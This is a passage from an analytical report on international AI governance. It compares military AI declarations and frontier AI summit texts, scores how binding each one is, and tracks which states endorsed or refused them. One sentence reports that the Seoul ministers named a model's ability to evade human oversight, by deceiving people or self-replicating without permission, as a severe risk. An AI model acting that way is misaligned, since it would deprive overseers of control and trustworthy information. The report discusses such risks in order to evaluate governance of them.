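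- **An off switch.** Deactivation is only an example, so the army could rely on spot checks instead.
- **Records of mistakes in use.** The documentation measure covers how a state develops a system, not what happens after each strike.
- **Public disclosure.** The government could publish a general account of its AI policy without revealing that the program exists.

Existing law may fill the first gap. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges its parties to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be prohibited. But the protocol does not define how to make that assessment, according to RSIS, and few countries have the capacity to do it. Software is also harder to assess than a missile. Assaad and Dorsey add that a review can miss the main danger. They think Lavender and Gospel, two systems Israel used to generate targets in Gaza, could in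 principle have passed a formal review, and that the trouble came from how the military used them, especially the number of targets they produced.

The Declaration has no measure on speed. The lack of a minimum review time is probably its most serious gap, because speed is often the reason for buying such a program. British forces tried out a prototype called ASGARD in Estonia in 2025, and its promoters said it cut the targeting process from hours or days to minutes. Human Rights Watch argues that, under humanitarian law, an army that chooses a faster method cannot then use the time pressure to excuse skipping precautions.

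A state that also followed the Pathways would keep an audit trail, have a way to report incidents, and consider a risk assessment before deployment. It could still set its own error rate and allow 20 seconds per target. Campaigners want firmer limits. The advocacy group Article 36, which shares its name with the treaty provision, wants rules to stop AI-driven systems from being the primary basis for life-and-death decisions. It also wants states to disclose their AI targeting functions and any harm they cause. Human Rights Watch has called for an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions.

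### Do the texts only restate the law?

In all four texts, governments affirm that military AI must comply with international law, which was already required. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, traces much of the rest of the Declaration to principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020 and to similar NATO principles. A country that already followed those principles had little to change.

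Human Rights Watch thinks the restatement can do harm. In its briefing, the group calls the language of "responsibility" imprecise and warns that it "risks erasing the obligations that states already owe". For instance, if governments describe checking a target as responsible practice, people may forget that it is a legal duty. The group adds that vague language makes it harder to see where new rules are needed.

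Other critics are more concerned that the Declaration might displace a treaty. An official of the campaign Stop Killer Robots called the February version "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and an attempt to undermine work on a treaty. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association found the principles commendable but warned that a state could endorse them and then "violate them with impunity".

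Defenders of the Declaration can answer that it covers subjects on which humanitarian law has few or no specific rules. An attacker must do everything feasible to verify a target, and Human Rights Watch reasons that this requires knowing how a system will perform. But the law does not specify who should inspect the training data, what an operator needs to learn, or how to monitor a program that keeps changing. It offers even less guidance on software that helps decide promotions. Steene and Jenks also stress that endorsing the Declaration requires practical work inside defence organisations.

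This reply is convincing about the range of subjects the Declaration covers, but less so about its standards. The Declaration put testing on the agenda of governments that may have had no policy on it, yet "appropriate and rigorous" gives an engineer almost no guidance. Despite its criticism, Human Rights Watch recommends that states develop common good practices on testing, legal reviews and auditing, which are largely the Declaration's own subjects. The International Committee of the Red Cross took a compatible position in its 2025 submission to the UN, which treated existing humanitarian law as the starting point and left room for further legal, policy or operational measures where necessary.

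## What states and companies promised about frontier AI

On the frontier track, governments promised mainly to study risks and keep meeting, while companies made the promises about which models they would build and release. On the military track, endorsing governments promised to change how their own armed forces work, and companies mostly received invitations. Much of this difference comes from who owns the systems. A defence ministry can test its own targeting software, but private companies build nearly all frontier models, so government promises about those models have to concern research, testing or future rules.

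### What governments agreed at Bletchley and Seoul

In the Bletchley Declaration, governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Their promises were much milder. They resolved to work together, to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety, and to meet again in 2024. They would build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and each country would develop its own policies, which "may differ based on national circumstances". These promises did not clearly require any country to pass a law or test a model.

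Governments placed a "particularly strong responsibility" on developers and encouraged them to be open about how they planned to measure and limit dangerous capabilities, but no developer signed the declaration.

In *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security*, a chapter in an earlier SIPRI yearbook, Boulanin calls the declaration "relatively weak in terms of political commitments". He still considers it a positive step because the United States and China both accepted that AI should be safe, human-centric and trustworthy. Bletchley's more practical results lay outside the declaration. Companies agreed to a plan for testing advanced models before and after deployment, and a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament lists a "State of the Science" report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

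Governments issued three texts at the Seoul summit in May 2024. In the leaders' text, *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024), leaders supported efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test models and study their risks. They only "note" the pledges that companies made at the same summit. Diplomats use that verb to acknowledge a document without endorsing it.

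The declaration has an annex about the institutes, *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024). In it, the leaders expressed a "shared ambition" to develop an international network. They said this "may include" steps such as sharing information about models, monitoring safety incidents and exchanging test sets, so a government could take none of these steps and still be consistent with the text.

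The next day, ministers from a larger group of countries went into more detail in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They described two kinds of capability that could pose severe risks. One is the ability to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or using chemical or biological weapons. The other is the ability or tendency to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or replicating without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify thresholds at which such risks would be severe without safeguards. They had "the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in France.

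The British hosts made the ministers' commitment sound firmer than it was. The UK government's press release on the last day, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, announced that countries had agreed "to develop shared risk thresholds". The ministers had written of identifying thresholds and of proposals for consideration, but had not promised that governments would all adopt the same thresholds.

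### What governments agreed at Paris and New Delhi

Bruun and colleagues summarise the six priorities of the February 2025 Paris statement as wider access to AI, trustworthy AI, innovation without market concentration, good effects on jobs, sustainability, and better coordination of international governance. Safety comes under trustworthy AI, where "safe" is listed alongside "open", "inclusive", "transparent" and "ethical". Signatories agreed on directions for further work but did not commit any particular ministry to act on severe risk.

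Governments promised even less at New Delhi a year later. Under most of the seven themes, they welcomed the benefits of AI and then acknowledged a charter, platform or playbook. The Indian government's copy of the declaration contains the phrase "take note" six times and the word "voluntary" ten times, but never "risk", "safety" or "harm". The closest passage says that understanding "the potential security aspects" of AI remains important. The Bletchley declaration, which is of similar length, contains "risk" or "risks" more than 15 times.

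The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft from 10 February 2026, matches the final text almost word for word, so the wording was close to final more than a week before the summit's declaration. The delegates in New Delhi therefore did not remove the risks from the text at the last minute.

### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu, made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul. AGORA, an online archive of AI policies, holds a copy titled *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which groups eight numbered paragraphs under three outcomes. The companies promised to manage the risks of their frontier models, make themselves accountable for doing so, and be appropriately transparent to outsiders. They agreed to demonstrate this by publishing a safety framework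 "focused on severe risks" before the summit in France.

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. Under the commitments, the company has to specify in this policy which risks it tests for, what result would be intolerable, which safeguards it would then apply, and what it will do if they are not good enough. It also has to assign staff and resources to carry out the policy.

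A company has to assess a model's risks throughout the model's life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessment should cover what the model can do, where people will use it, how they might misuse it and how well the safeguards work. It should also consider results from outside testers, "as appropriate".

The thresholds are the most important part. Each company promised to set the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable without adequate safeguards, explain how it chose that level, and give specific examples. Each also promised to monitor how close its models are to that level.

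Suppose a company's threshold for biological weapons is that a model must not give someone with basic laboratory training enough help to produce a dangerous virus. Before release, its testers find that a new model can give that much help. The company can train the model to refuse such requests, monitor accounts for suspicious use, and tighten security around the model's weights, the numbers that a thief would need to run a copy without the company's controls. It can still release the model if it then assesses the remaining risk as below the threshold. If no safeguard is sufficient, the company has committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

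In the press release, Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, described the company thresholds as levels of risk "beyond which they won't release their models". This is accurate only for the risk that remains after safeguards, because a company can release a model with a very dangerous capability if it believes its safeguards will hold. Donelan said the task for governments was to set thresholds "where risks become severe". Governments would use such a threshold to classify a risk, whereas a company is supposed to decide what to do when a model reaches its threshold.

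The promise not to develop or deploy is the strongest in any of the frontier texts, and it has several weaknesses:

- The company sets the threshold, designs the tests and judges the remaining risk. Its home government and other "trusted actors" should have input, but no outsider can overrule the result.
- Testing during training is required only "as appropriate". A company could therefore discover the danger after it has built the model, when a promise not to develop it comes too late.
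- The companies defined "frontier AI" and "home governments", but not "deploy". It is unclear whether a company deploys a model when only its own staff use it.

The companies accepted two useful limits on their discretion. A note to the commitments states that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", so a threshold that nobody can test would not satisfy it. Companies may also change their approach as the science develops, including by weakening their frameworks, but they have to announce the change publicly and give reasons.

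On accountability, companies promised to maintain internal governance, which leaves them answerable mostly to themselves. On transparency, they promised to publish how they carry out the commitments. They may withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal business secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society, but they should still share those details with trusted actors, such as their home governments. The military texts have a looser exception for national security, which doesn't require weighing secrecy against the public benefit. Under the last paragraph of the commitments, companies have to explain how outsiders are involved in assessing risks, "if at all", so a company could comply by writing that it involves nobody.

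The companies also affirmed current good practices. They said they would attack their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming) and have outsiders do the same. They would also guard against insider threats, reward people who report flaws, help users recognise AI-generated audio and video, and report publicly what their models can and cannot do.

### Scoring the frontier texts

The table uses the same three dimensions as the scores for the military texts.

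| Text | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Low: governments "resolve" to cooperate and "encourage" others to act | Low: the risks are specific, but the responses are not | None: governments support research and further summits |
| Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent (2024) | Low: leaders "support", "strive" and "intend" | Low: the possible joint steps are optional | None: safety institutes share research but cannot rule on a promise |
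| Seoul Ministerial Statement (2024) | Low: ministers "plan" to identify thresholds | Low to medium: it names dangerous capabilities and a target date | None: no body decides whether a threshold is adequate |
| Paris statement (2025) | Low: signatories set priorities | Low: broad aims with no required measures | None |
| New Delhi Declaration (2026) | Very low: governments mainly take note of voluntary initiatives | Low: hardly any sentence describes an act that a government could fail to perform | None |
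| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (2024) | Low: voluntary, though companies say they "will" act and "commit" to stop in extreme cases | Medium: the contents and deadline of the framework are clear, but each company sets its own thresholds | None: outsiders may advise, and the company decides |

The company pledge is more precise than the state declarations, though it has no more legal force. When the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025, a reader could check whether each company had a safety framework on its website, and whether it contained thresholds and a procedure to follow if they were exceeded, without access to the company's models. Finding out whether the thresholds were sensible, or whether the company followed them, would be much harder.

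Among the state texts on both tracks, the Seoul Ministerial Statement comes closest to a firm commitment. The ministers aimed to have threshold proposals ready by the Paris summit, but they called this an ambition and made it a joint task, so no single government would be at fault if the proposals never appeared. They also looked forward to the final version of Bengio's report before Paris. It came out in January 2025, but scientists wrote it, and it did not require the signatories to change anything.

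No state text on either track contains a firm promise that each signatory will publish a particular document by a particular date. The Bletchley governments had a date for their next meeting, but whether they kept it, though easy to check, is little evidence of safety. On the military track, the Political Declaration has the most specific duties of any state text but no deadline for carrying them out. Boulanin describes a global commission as the key element of the 2023 Call to Action, but by the end of that year the organisers had not announced its members or its programme of work.

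### From severe risk to access and adoption

The UK government focused the first summit on misuse and loss of control, according to its introduction for participants, *AI Safety Summit* (2023). Officials acknowledged that misinformation, discrimination and mass automation were real problems but thought existing international processes could handle them better. They also wanted a small meeting of about 100 people.

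France deliberately widened the subject of its summit. The AI Action Summit's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* describes "a shift from science fiction to reality" and a plan to showcase 50 projects in the public interest. The organisers had involved more than 700 stakeholders in working groups and consulted 800 companies and civil society organisations. France also wanted to attract investment in its AI industry, and announced commitments of more than €109 billion, according to *France’s AI Action Summit*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. India went further in the same direction. The headline of Nolan (2026), *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, in the business magazine Fortune, mentioned "a $200 billion boost" alongside the declaration.

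People who had come to Paris to discuss advanced AI thought the summit series had lost its purpose. Transformer's *Leaked* (2025), a report on a draft from 30 January, quotes the campaigner Andrea Miotti, who complained that the draft contained "absolutely nothing" about the security risks of superintelligent systems. Bruun and colleagues describe other grievances. The organisers did not invite Bengio to present his report in the official programme, although governments had asked for the report at Bletchley. The programme also gave companies no clear opportunity to report on their Seoul pledges. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, urged governments not to sign.

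Others welcomed the change. Bruun and colleagues report that critics of the focus on catastrophic risk were glad to discuss the energy use of large models, bias, and the poor performance of AI outside the English-speaking world. The French organisers wrote that people consulted around the world did not want to be "passive consumers" of AI and wanted a part in its design and governance. Countries with no frontier developer have a good argument for this. They can do little about how an American company tests its models, but they have an immediate interest in affordable computing power, training and software in their own languages. The New Delhi summit, the first of the series in the Global South, produced a text about those interests.

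The broader concerns of the later summits were also present from the beginning. At Bletchley, governments supported policies to help developing countries build AI capacity, and at Seoul, ministers wanted those countries to take part in governance.

This is a convincing argument for adding access and development to the agenda, but a weak one for removing severe risk. The Seoul ministers covered both in a statement that deals with biological weapons and models that evade oversight, and also with small businesses, AI education and low-power chips. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all supported it, so pressure from countries outside the leading group cannot fully explain why the risks had disappeared from the text by 2026. The hosts' interest in investment probably contributed, as did the search for wording that almost everyone could accept. The United States, which had refused to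 sign at Paris, endorsed the New Delhi text, as did China and Russia.

### Military use in the frontier texts

The Bletchley Declaration contains nothing about armed forces. In it, governments expressed concern about "intentional misuse", which could cover misuse of AI by a state as well as by a criminal, but the British introduction described the concern as misuse by "non-state actors".

The Seoul ministers also limited their description of severe risk from chemical and biological weapons to non-state actors. It covers a terrorist group that uses a model to make nerve gas, but not a government weapons laboratory that does the same. The ministers did refer to the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, which already bind the states that have joined them.

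The ministers recognised their role in setting up frameworks for "commercially or publicly available" frontier models, and the leaders used a similar phrase about the work of the safety institutes. A model that a company builds only for an army is probably not covered by this wording. However, the ministers' passages on external evaluations and risk thresholds do not repeat the limit.

The evidence that the Bletchley hosts left out military use deliberately is indirect. Boulanin reports that observers saw the civilian focus as an effort to avoid competing with other processes, including the CCW and the UN Security Council. The British member of parliament Darren Jones had predicted the omission for a different reason. In UKTN's *UK summit is first step on long road to global AI safety* (August 2023), he pointed to the deadlock over autonomous weapons at the UN and saw little hope of consensus.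 If China attended, he wrote, "the military aspect will be off the agenda". China did attend. The two explanations are compatible, but neither comes from the hosts. In their introduction, the hosts gave reasons for leaving out other subjects but did not discuss military AI.

A House of Lords committee on AI in weapons welcomed the summit but noted that it "did not cover defence", Computer Weekly reported. The committee encouraged ministers to apply the Bletchley principles to military AI. Ministers replied in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) that the principles were "well aligned" with existing defence policy and that they would "examine options" for applying them more explicitly. They added that the Ministry of Defence would work with the new AI Safety Institute to understand threats from frontier AI. The response treats frontier AI mainly as a danger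 to Britain and leaves the ministry's own use of it to defence policy.

France kept military AI out of the main statement of the Paris AI Action Summit but gave it a separate place at the event. The copy of the statement that EU officials circulated on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit opened, already had the note restricting it to civil uses. On the first day of the summit, the French defence ministry held separate "Military Talks" at the École Militaire, according to HCSS. Governments could also sign the separate declaration on weapons, which *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes as a call for restrictions on fully autonomous military systems and for human oversight in war. *Statement from AI Now Co-EDs Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West* criticises the "prominence of military AI across the Summit agenda" and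 attributes it to the logic of an AI race.

Neither the New Delhi Declaration nor the draft from the week before mentions military use. Unlike the French statement, the declaration has no note excluding the subject, so it is unclear from the text alone whether India left it out deliberately or never considered it.

The company commitments apply to frontier models in general and make no exception for military customers either. A company that supplies a model to a defence ministry should still consider the context of its use and how people might misuse it. The commitments are therefore the only frontier AI text with a practical promise that could apply to a model used by an army. But each company chooses which severe risks to set thresholds for, and it could publish a complete framework that covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but does not mention mistaken targeting.

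## Who endorsed which text, and who refused

An endorsement is a state's public statement of support for a non-binding text, and governments gave theirs in different ways. The Bletchley list, which the Italian university LUMSA reproduces, begins "The countries represented were" and includes every government that accepted the invitation. At A Coruña, 85 governments attended, and each then had to decide whether to endorse the text.

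A government may endorse a text for reasons other than agreeing with it. Iceland has no army, so it promised little about its own conduct when it endorsed the American Political Declaration. It was more likely supporting its allies. By November 2023, all of NATO's 31 members except Norway and Poland had endorsed the declaration.

A government that wanted a say in the next version also had a reason to endorse this one. Under the closing commitments that Steene and Jenks reproduce, the endorsing states hold discussions with one another and may "refine these measures or establish additional measures". Other countries were not completely excluded. When the endorsers first met, in March 2024, there were 54 of them, but participants came from 60 countries, according to the law firm Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024).

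A country's absence from the list of endorsers is just as hard to interpret. Russia did not endorse the Blueprint for Action, but South Korea had not invited it to the summit, because of the invasion of Ukraine.

### How many states endorsed each text

The table gives the counts for the military texts. States could join any of these texts after its launch, so a count is hard to interpret without a date.

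| Text | States attending | Endorsers at launch | Later total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action (February 2023) | About 80 | 57 to 60 | More than 50, in a 2026 account |
| Political Declaration, revised (November 2023) | No summit | 31 or 32 | 58 (end of December 2024) |
| Blueprint for Action (September 2024) | More than 90 | 61 | 63 |
| Pathways to Action (February 2026) | 85 | 35 | 45 |

Endorsements of the Political Declaration grew quickly at first. Steene and Jenks say Harris announced 32 endorsing states on 1 November 2023, while DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI* counted 31. The U.S. State Department named 46 states on 13 November, including the United States. The total was 47 about a week later, according to the Pentagon news article *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023). Bruun and colleagues count 58 by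 the end of 2024.

Reports differ on how many endorsed the Call to Action. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* gives 57 states, while Courthouse News reported 60 on the day and another 20 that attended but did not sign. The official list is the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Endorsing Countries and Territories* (2023). Its title suggests that some entries may not be states, which could explain part of the difference.

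The South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) reports 61 supporters of the Blueprint. Bruun and colleagues later counted 63.

Support at A Coruña was weaker than at The Hague or Seoul. About three quarters of the states at The Hague signed before they left, as did about two thirds in Seoul. At A Coruña, 35 of 85 did (41%), according to Waldersee's Reuters report *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Five more had joined by 26 February, when RSIS counted 40. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45 states, 18 fewer than the Blueprint.

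On the frontier track, 28 states and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. The Seoul leaders' declaration names only ten states and the EU, as reproduced in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The UK government lists 27 states and the EU for the Seoul ministerial statement. That list includes Mexico and New Zealand, which were not on the Bletchley list, but not Brazil, China or Ireland, which were.

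The AI Action Summit list of 11 February 2025 names 57 countries that endorsed the Paris statement. It numbers them 1 to 58 because Estonia appears twice, as 15 and 16. Later lists add Cambodia, which brings the total to the 58 that news reports usually give. Another 15 entries are international bodies, research institutes, campaign groups and one company, Hugging Face. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reports 64 signatories, which matches the 58 numbered country entries plus six intergovernmental organisations.

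Nearly half the states on the Paris list are the 27 EU members, which decided jointly, before the summit began, to endorse the text. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that all delegations voted in favour on 6 February.

CSIS called the Paris text the most inclusive so far, comparing it with 29 signatories at Bletchley and 11 at Seoul. The Seoul figure counts only the leaders' list. Using the ministers' list instead, the number of signatories fell only from 29 at Bletchley to 28 at Seoul, then rose to about 60 in Paris.

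### Ten governments and seven texts

The table shows where ten governments stood on the main texts up to Paris and A Coruña. The Political Declaration column follows the State Department's list of 13 November 2023. A question mark means the endorsement is unconfirmed.

| State | Call to Action | Political Declaration | Blueprint | Pathways | Bletchley | Seoul ministers | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
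| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| China | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Russia | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| India | ? | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Israel | ? | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| France | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
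| Netherlands | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ukraine | ? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

France, South Korea and the Netherlands endorsed all seven texts, and each hosted or co-hosted at least one of the summits. Russia endorsed none of the seven. A year after Paris, however, the United States, China and Russia all endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, the only text on either track that all three support.

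China endorsed the REAIM Call to Action at The Hague in 2023 but not the Blueprint at Seoul in 2024. Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence* and Courthouse News both listed China among the signatories of the Call to Action, and Just Security included every permanent member of the Security Council except Russia. According to Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024), China sent a delegation to Seoul and took part in the ministerial dialogue but did not support the Blueprint. Waldersee's article describes the endorsers at the two summits together as about 60 nations "excluding China", which is true only of Seoul.

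India endorsed every frontier text in the table and hosted the next summit, but it did not endorse the three military texts on which its position is clear. Israel followed much the same pattern until Paris.

Ukraine's "No" under the Political Declaration is certain only as of November 2023, since 12 more states joined over the following year. Ukraine was at war when it endorsed the Blueprint in 2024 and the Pathways in 2026, so being at war does not by itself keep a government from signing. DailyAI suggested that Israel and Ukraine had stayed out of the Declaration because both were using AI in wars at the time, which may still be right about Israel.

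### How many Bletchley states endorsed the military texts

Of the 28 states at Bletchley, 18 also endorsed the Pathways to Action, and at least 14 endorsed the Political Declaration. The second number is a minimum because it comes from the November 2023 list. The 28 states divide into four groups:

- **Both military texts (13):** Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Türkiye and the United Kingdom.
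- **The Pathways only (5):** Chile, Kenya, the Philippines, Switzerland and Ukraine.
- **The Political Declaration only (1):** the United States.
- **Neither (9):** Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Israel, Nigeria, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

All of the 13 states in the first group except Ireland and Singapore are formal military allies of the United States. None of the nine states that endorsed neither text belongs to NATO.

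Those nine were still interested in AI summits after Bletchley. Each endorsed at least one more frontier text, and seven supported the Seoul ministers' statement. They were willing to endorse a text about catastrophic risks from civilian AI, which for most of them meant risks from other countries' companies, but not one about their own armed forces.

Not all nine necessarily oppose limits on military AI. Brazil spoke for the states that wanted to start negotiating on autonomous weapons, and a government that wants a treaty may see little point in endorsing a voluntary text. Some of the nine may not have attended the REAIM summit in Spain.

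### The refusals at Paris

The United States and Britain stayed off the Paris list together, but they appear to have had nearly opposite complaints.

A spokesperson for Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, said Britain would sign only initiatives "in the UK's national interest", according to a Reuters report by Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill. In a separate statement, the government said the text did not go far enough in defining global governance of AI or in dealing with its effects on national security. The security objection is believable from the host of the first summit, but the governance objection is less convincing because Britain had been happy with the Bletchley Declaration, which set up no governing body either.

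The Americans gave no immediate reason. The closest they came was Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit, in which he warned that "excessive regulation" would deter innovation, as DW (2025) reported. The statement regulates nothing, so the speech explains the administration's attitude better than this particular refusal. The law firm Pinsent Masons found the precise reasons unclear but noted that parts of the text conflicted with the new administration's direction. Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on safe and trustworthy AI the month before. The statement also has passages on sustainability, gender equality and a UN dialogue on AI governance, which the White House probably did not want to endorse.

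The Élysée said more countries could still join in the hours after the event. Four other Bletchley states were missing from its list of 11 February: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye.

### The refusals at A Coruña

Waldersee quotes no American or Chinese official on why the two countries did not endorse the Pathways, so their motives have to be inferred. The United States had voted against the General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons two months earlier, which shows that its refusal at A Coruña was not an isolated decision. China had already declined to endorse the Blueprint at the previous REAIM summit, so only the American refusal was a reversal. RSIS points out that the Pathways is the first REAIM text that neither country endorsed.

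Several summit attendees and delegates told Waldersee that some countries hesitated to sign joint agreements because of tension between the United States and its European allies and uncertainty about the future of the relationship. RSIS also cites this tension, which it links to fears in early 2026 that the United States would annex Greenland. It attributes some loss of momentum to the summit's delay from 2025 to 2026 as well.

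Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which every government might be safer if all of them restrained their use of military AI, but none wants to hold back alone while its adversaries press ahead. The dilemma is a good explanation of why states avoid binding limits, but a weaker one of why they would avoid a text as flexible as the Pathways, which the Netherlands signed despite facing the same dilemma.

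Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research who advised on the process, gave a simpler reason: some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even non-binding ones.

Another theory is that states had shifted their attention to the UN General Assembly, which has adopted resolutions on military AI since 2024. RSIS calls this misleading because the Netherlands and South Korea, which founded REAIM, also sponsored those resolutions.

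### Which explanations fit the record

China clearly cares who sponsors a text. It stayed out of the American declaration from the start, which DailyAI attributed more to who wrote it than to what it said. At The Hague, China had recommended working through the UN. But sponsorship can't fully explain which countries endorsed which texts. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored both the Call to Action, which China endorsed, and the Blueprint, which it did not. Israel did not join the American declaration, even though it is one of Washington's closest partners.

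China's choices fit the content of the texts better. It endorsed the Call to Action and the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi declarations, which are all vague about what a government has to do. It stayed out of the three most specific texts, the Political Declaration, the Pathways and the Seoul ministers' statement. In 2023, analysts cited in Wang's South China Morning Post article *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join* similarly said that China was more interested in multilateral discussions than in agreeing to limit its military options.

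The Blueprint fits this pattern less well. It is only slightly more demanding than the Call to Action, although it contains the rule about human control of nuclear weapons. If that rule was the obstacle, removing it from the Pathways was not enough to bring China back. Bruun and colleagues call China's reasons for not endorsing the Seoul ministers' statement unclear, and mention speculation that China saw the summit as promoting a Western view of AI governance. China had attended that summit as well.

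The change of government in January 2025 explains the United States' decisions much better than the content of the texts does. All five American endorsements in the table came before the change, and both refusals came after. Under Biden, the United States wrote the most demanding of the military texts and endorsed the Seoul ministers' statement, but under Trump it refused the Paris statement, which would have committed it to almost nothing.

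The Trump administration did endorse the New Delhi Declaration, which leaves out the risks of AI. It therefore seems to object to particular kinds of content, and perhaps to European hosts, rather than to declarations as such. Three decisions are too few to separate the effect of the content from that of the host.

Britain also changed its government, in July 2024, but its record has no similar break. The new government endorsed the Blueprint, refused the Paris statement and then endorsed the Pathways. Britain did not side with Washington in Spain, though it may have refused the Paris statement a year earlier as a favour to Washington.

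The Spanish list only partly supports the transatlantic explanation, that European governments stayed away to avoid annoying the United States. Of NATO's 32 members, 24 endorsed the Pathways. Apart from the United States itself, the missing allies are Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Poland and Slovakia. Six of these seven had endorsed the American declaration in 2023, and several depend heavily on American protection against Russia, so the delegates' account may well be true of them. But Finland and Norway, which also border Russia, both signed, as did Ukraine, which depended on American support more than any of the seven. Tension with Washington probably kept a handful of European governments from signing, too few to account for the difference between 63 and 45.

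Much of the remaining difference must come from outside Europe and from states with smaller armed forces. Libya, Liberia and Malawi, for example, endorsed the Political Declaration but not the Pathways, and they had less reason to worry about Greenland. The delay, Afina's point about concrete policies and the absence of American lobbying are all plausible explanations, but the lists alone are not enough to choose between them.

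### Long lists and strong texts

Supporters of the Political Declaration emphasize how many countries have endorsed it and how varied they are. CNAS called the new signatories the most significant part of the November 2023 update. An American official told Breaking Defense that the government valued "a range of perspectives, a range of experiences". On this view, a principle gains force as more governments repeat it, and a country that has endorsed it will find it a little harder to later deny that the principle exists.

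A critic quoted in *U.S. to hold a meeting with dozens of allies*, an article on the conservative American news site The Blaze, dismissed the same list as "a hodgepodge of nations" and said that the countries whose military uses of AI were most worrying were not on it. In March 2024, Brazil, China, India, Israel, Russia and Saudi Arabia were among the countries not on the list.

Both sides have a point, and both show why the number of endorsers is a poor measure. The share of the relevant activity that endorsers control is more useful. For the frontier AI commitments, the United States and China are home to most of the leading developers, so a text that lacks either country misses a large share of the models. Bletchley had both among its 28 states, while Paris had about twice as many states but lacked the United States.

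By the same measure, the Pathways lost a great deal when the United States did not endorse it, and China, Russia, India and Israel never did either. It still covers several large armed forces, including those of France, Britain, South Korea, Türkiye and Pakistan. Ukraine also endorsed it, and has more recent experience of using AI in combat than almost any other endorser. If those governments trained their operators and kept audit trails as the text recommends, the effect on warfare could be considerable.

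A long list of endorsers is worth little if they do nothing afterwards, as RSIS complained about the Blueprint. CSIS found few concrete actions in the Paris statement despite its broad support. New Delhi is the extreme case, where the United States, China and Russia all endorsed the same statement. That is a diplomatic achievement, but it took the least demanding text on either track.

Governments do not always have to choose between broad support and firm commitments, however. The Political Declaration commits its endorsers more firmly than the Pathways does, and it has 13 more of them. Its sponsor, the United States, is a superpower that spent months gathering support and dropped the nuclear paragraph to get it. The Political Declaration began with no co-signatories, so the Pathways' short list could also grow. But Spain has less diplomatic weight to put behind the Pathways, and the United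 States has not endorsed it.

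## What was set up to follow the promises through

A follow-up mechanism is any meeting, report, working group or institution that keeps a commitment under discussion after governments or companies have made it. Both tracks have several. The kinds differ mostly in how much they can do between summits without a new political decision or new money. Ranked on that basis, from weakest to strongest, they are:

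1. **Repeat meetings.** Ministers come back to the subject every year or so, but each host sets the agenda and can leave the last summit's promises off it.
2. **Expert reports.** A panel collects the evidence and publishes it. Governments can ignore the findings, though they can no longer say that nobody told them.
3. **Working groups.** The officials who have to carry out a promise compare methods with their counterparts abroad, for as long as the lead governments keep sending people.
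4. **Permanent institutions.** Full-time staff with their own budget can run tests and build up expertise.

The ranking is about capacity, so a well-run summit can still achieve more than a neglected institute.

### The Political Declaration's working groups

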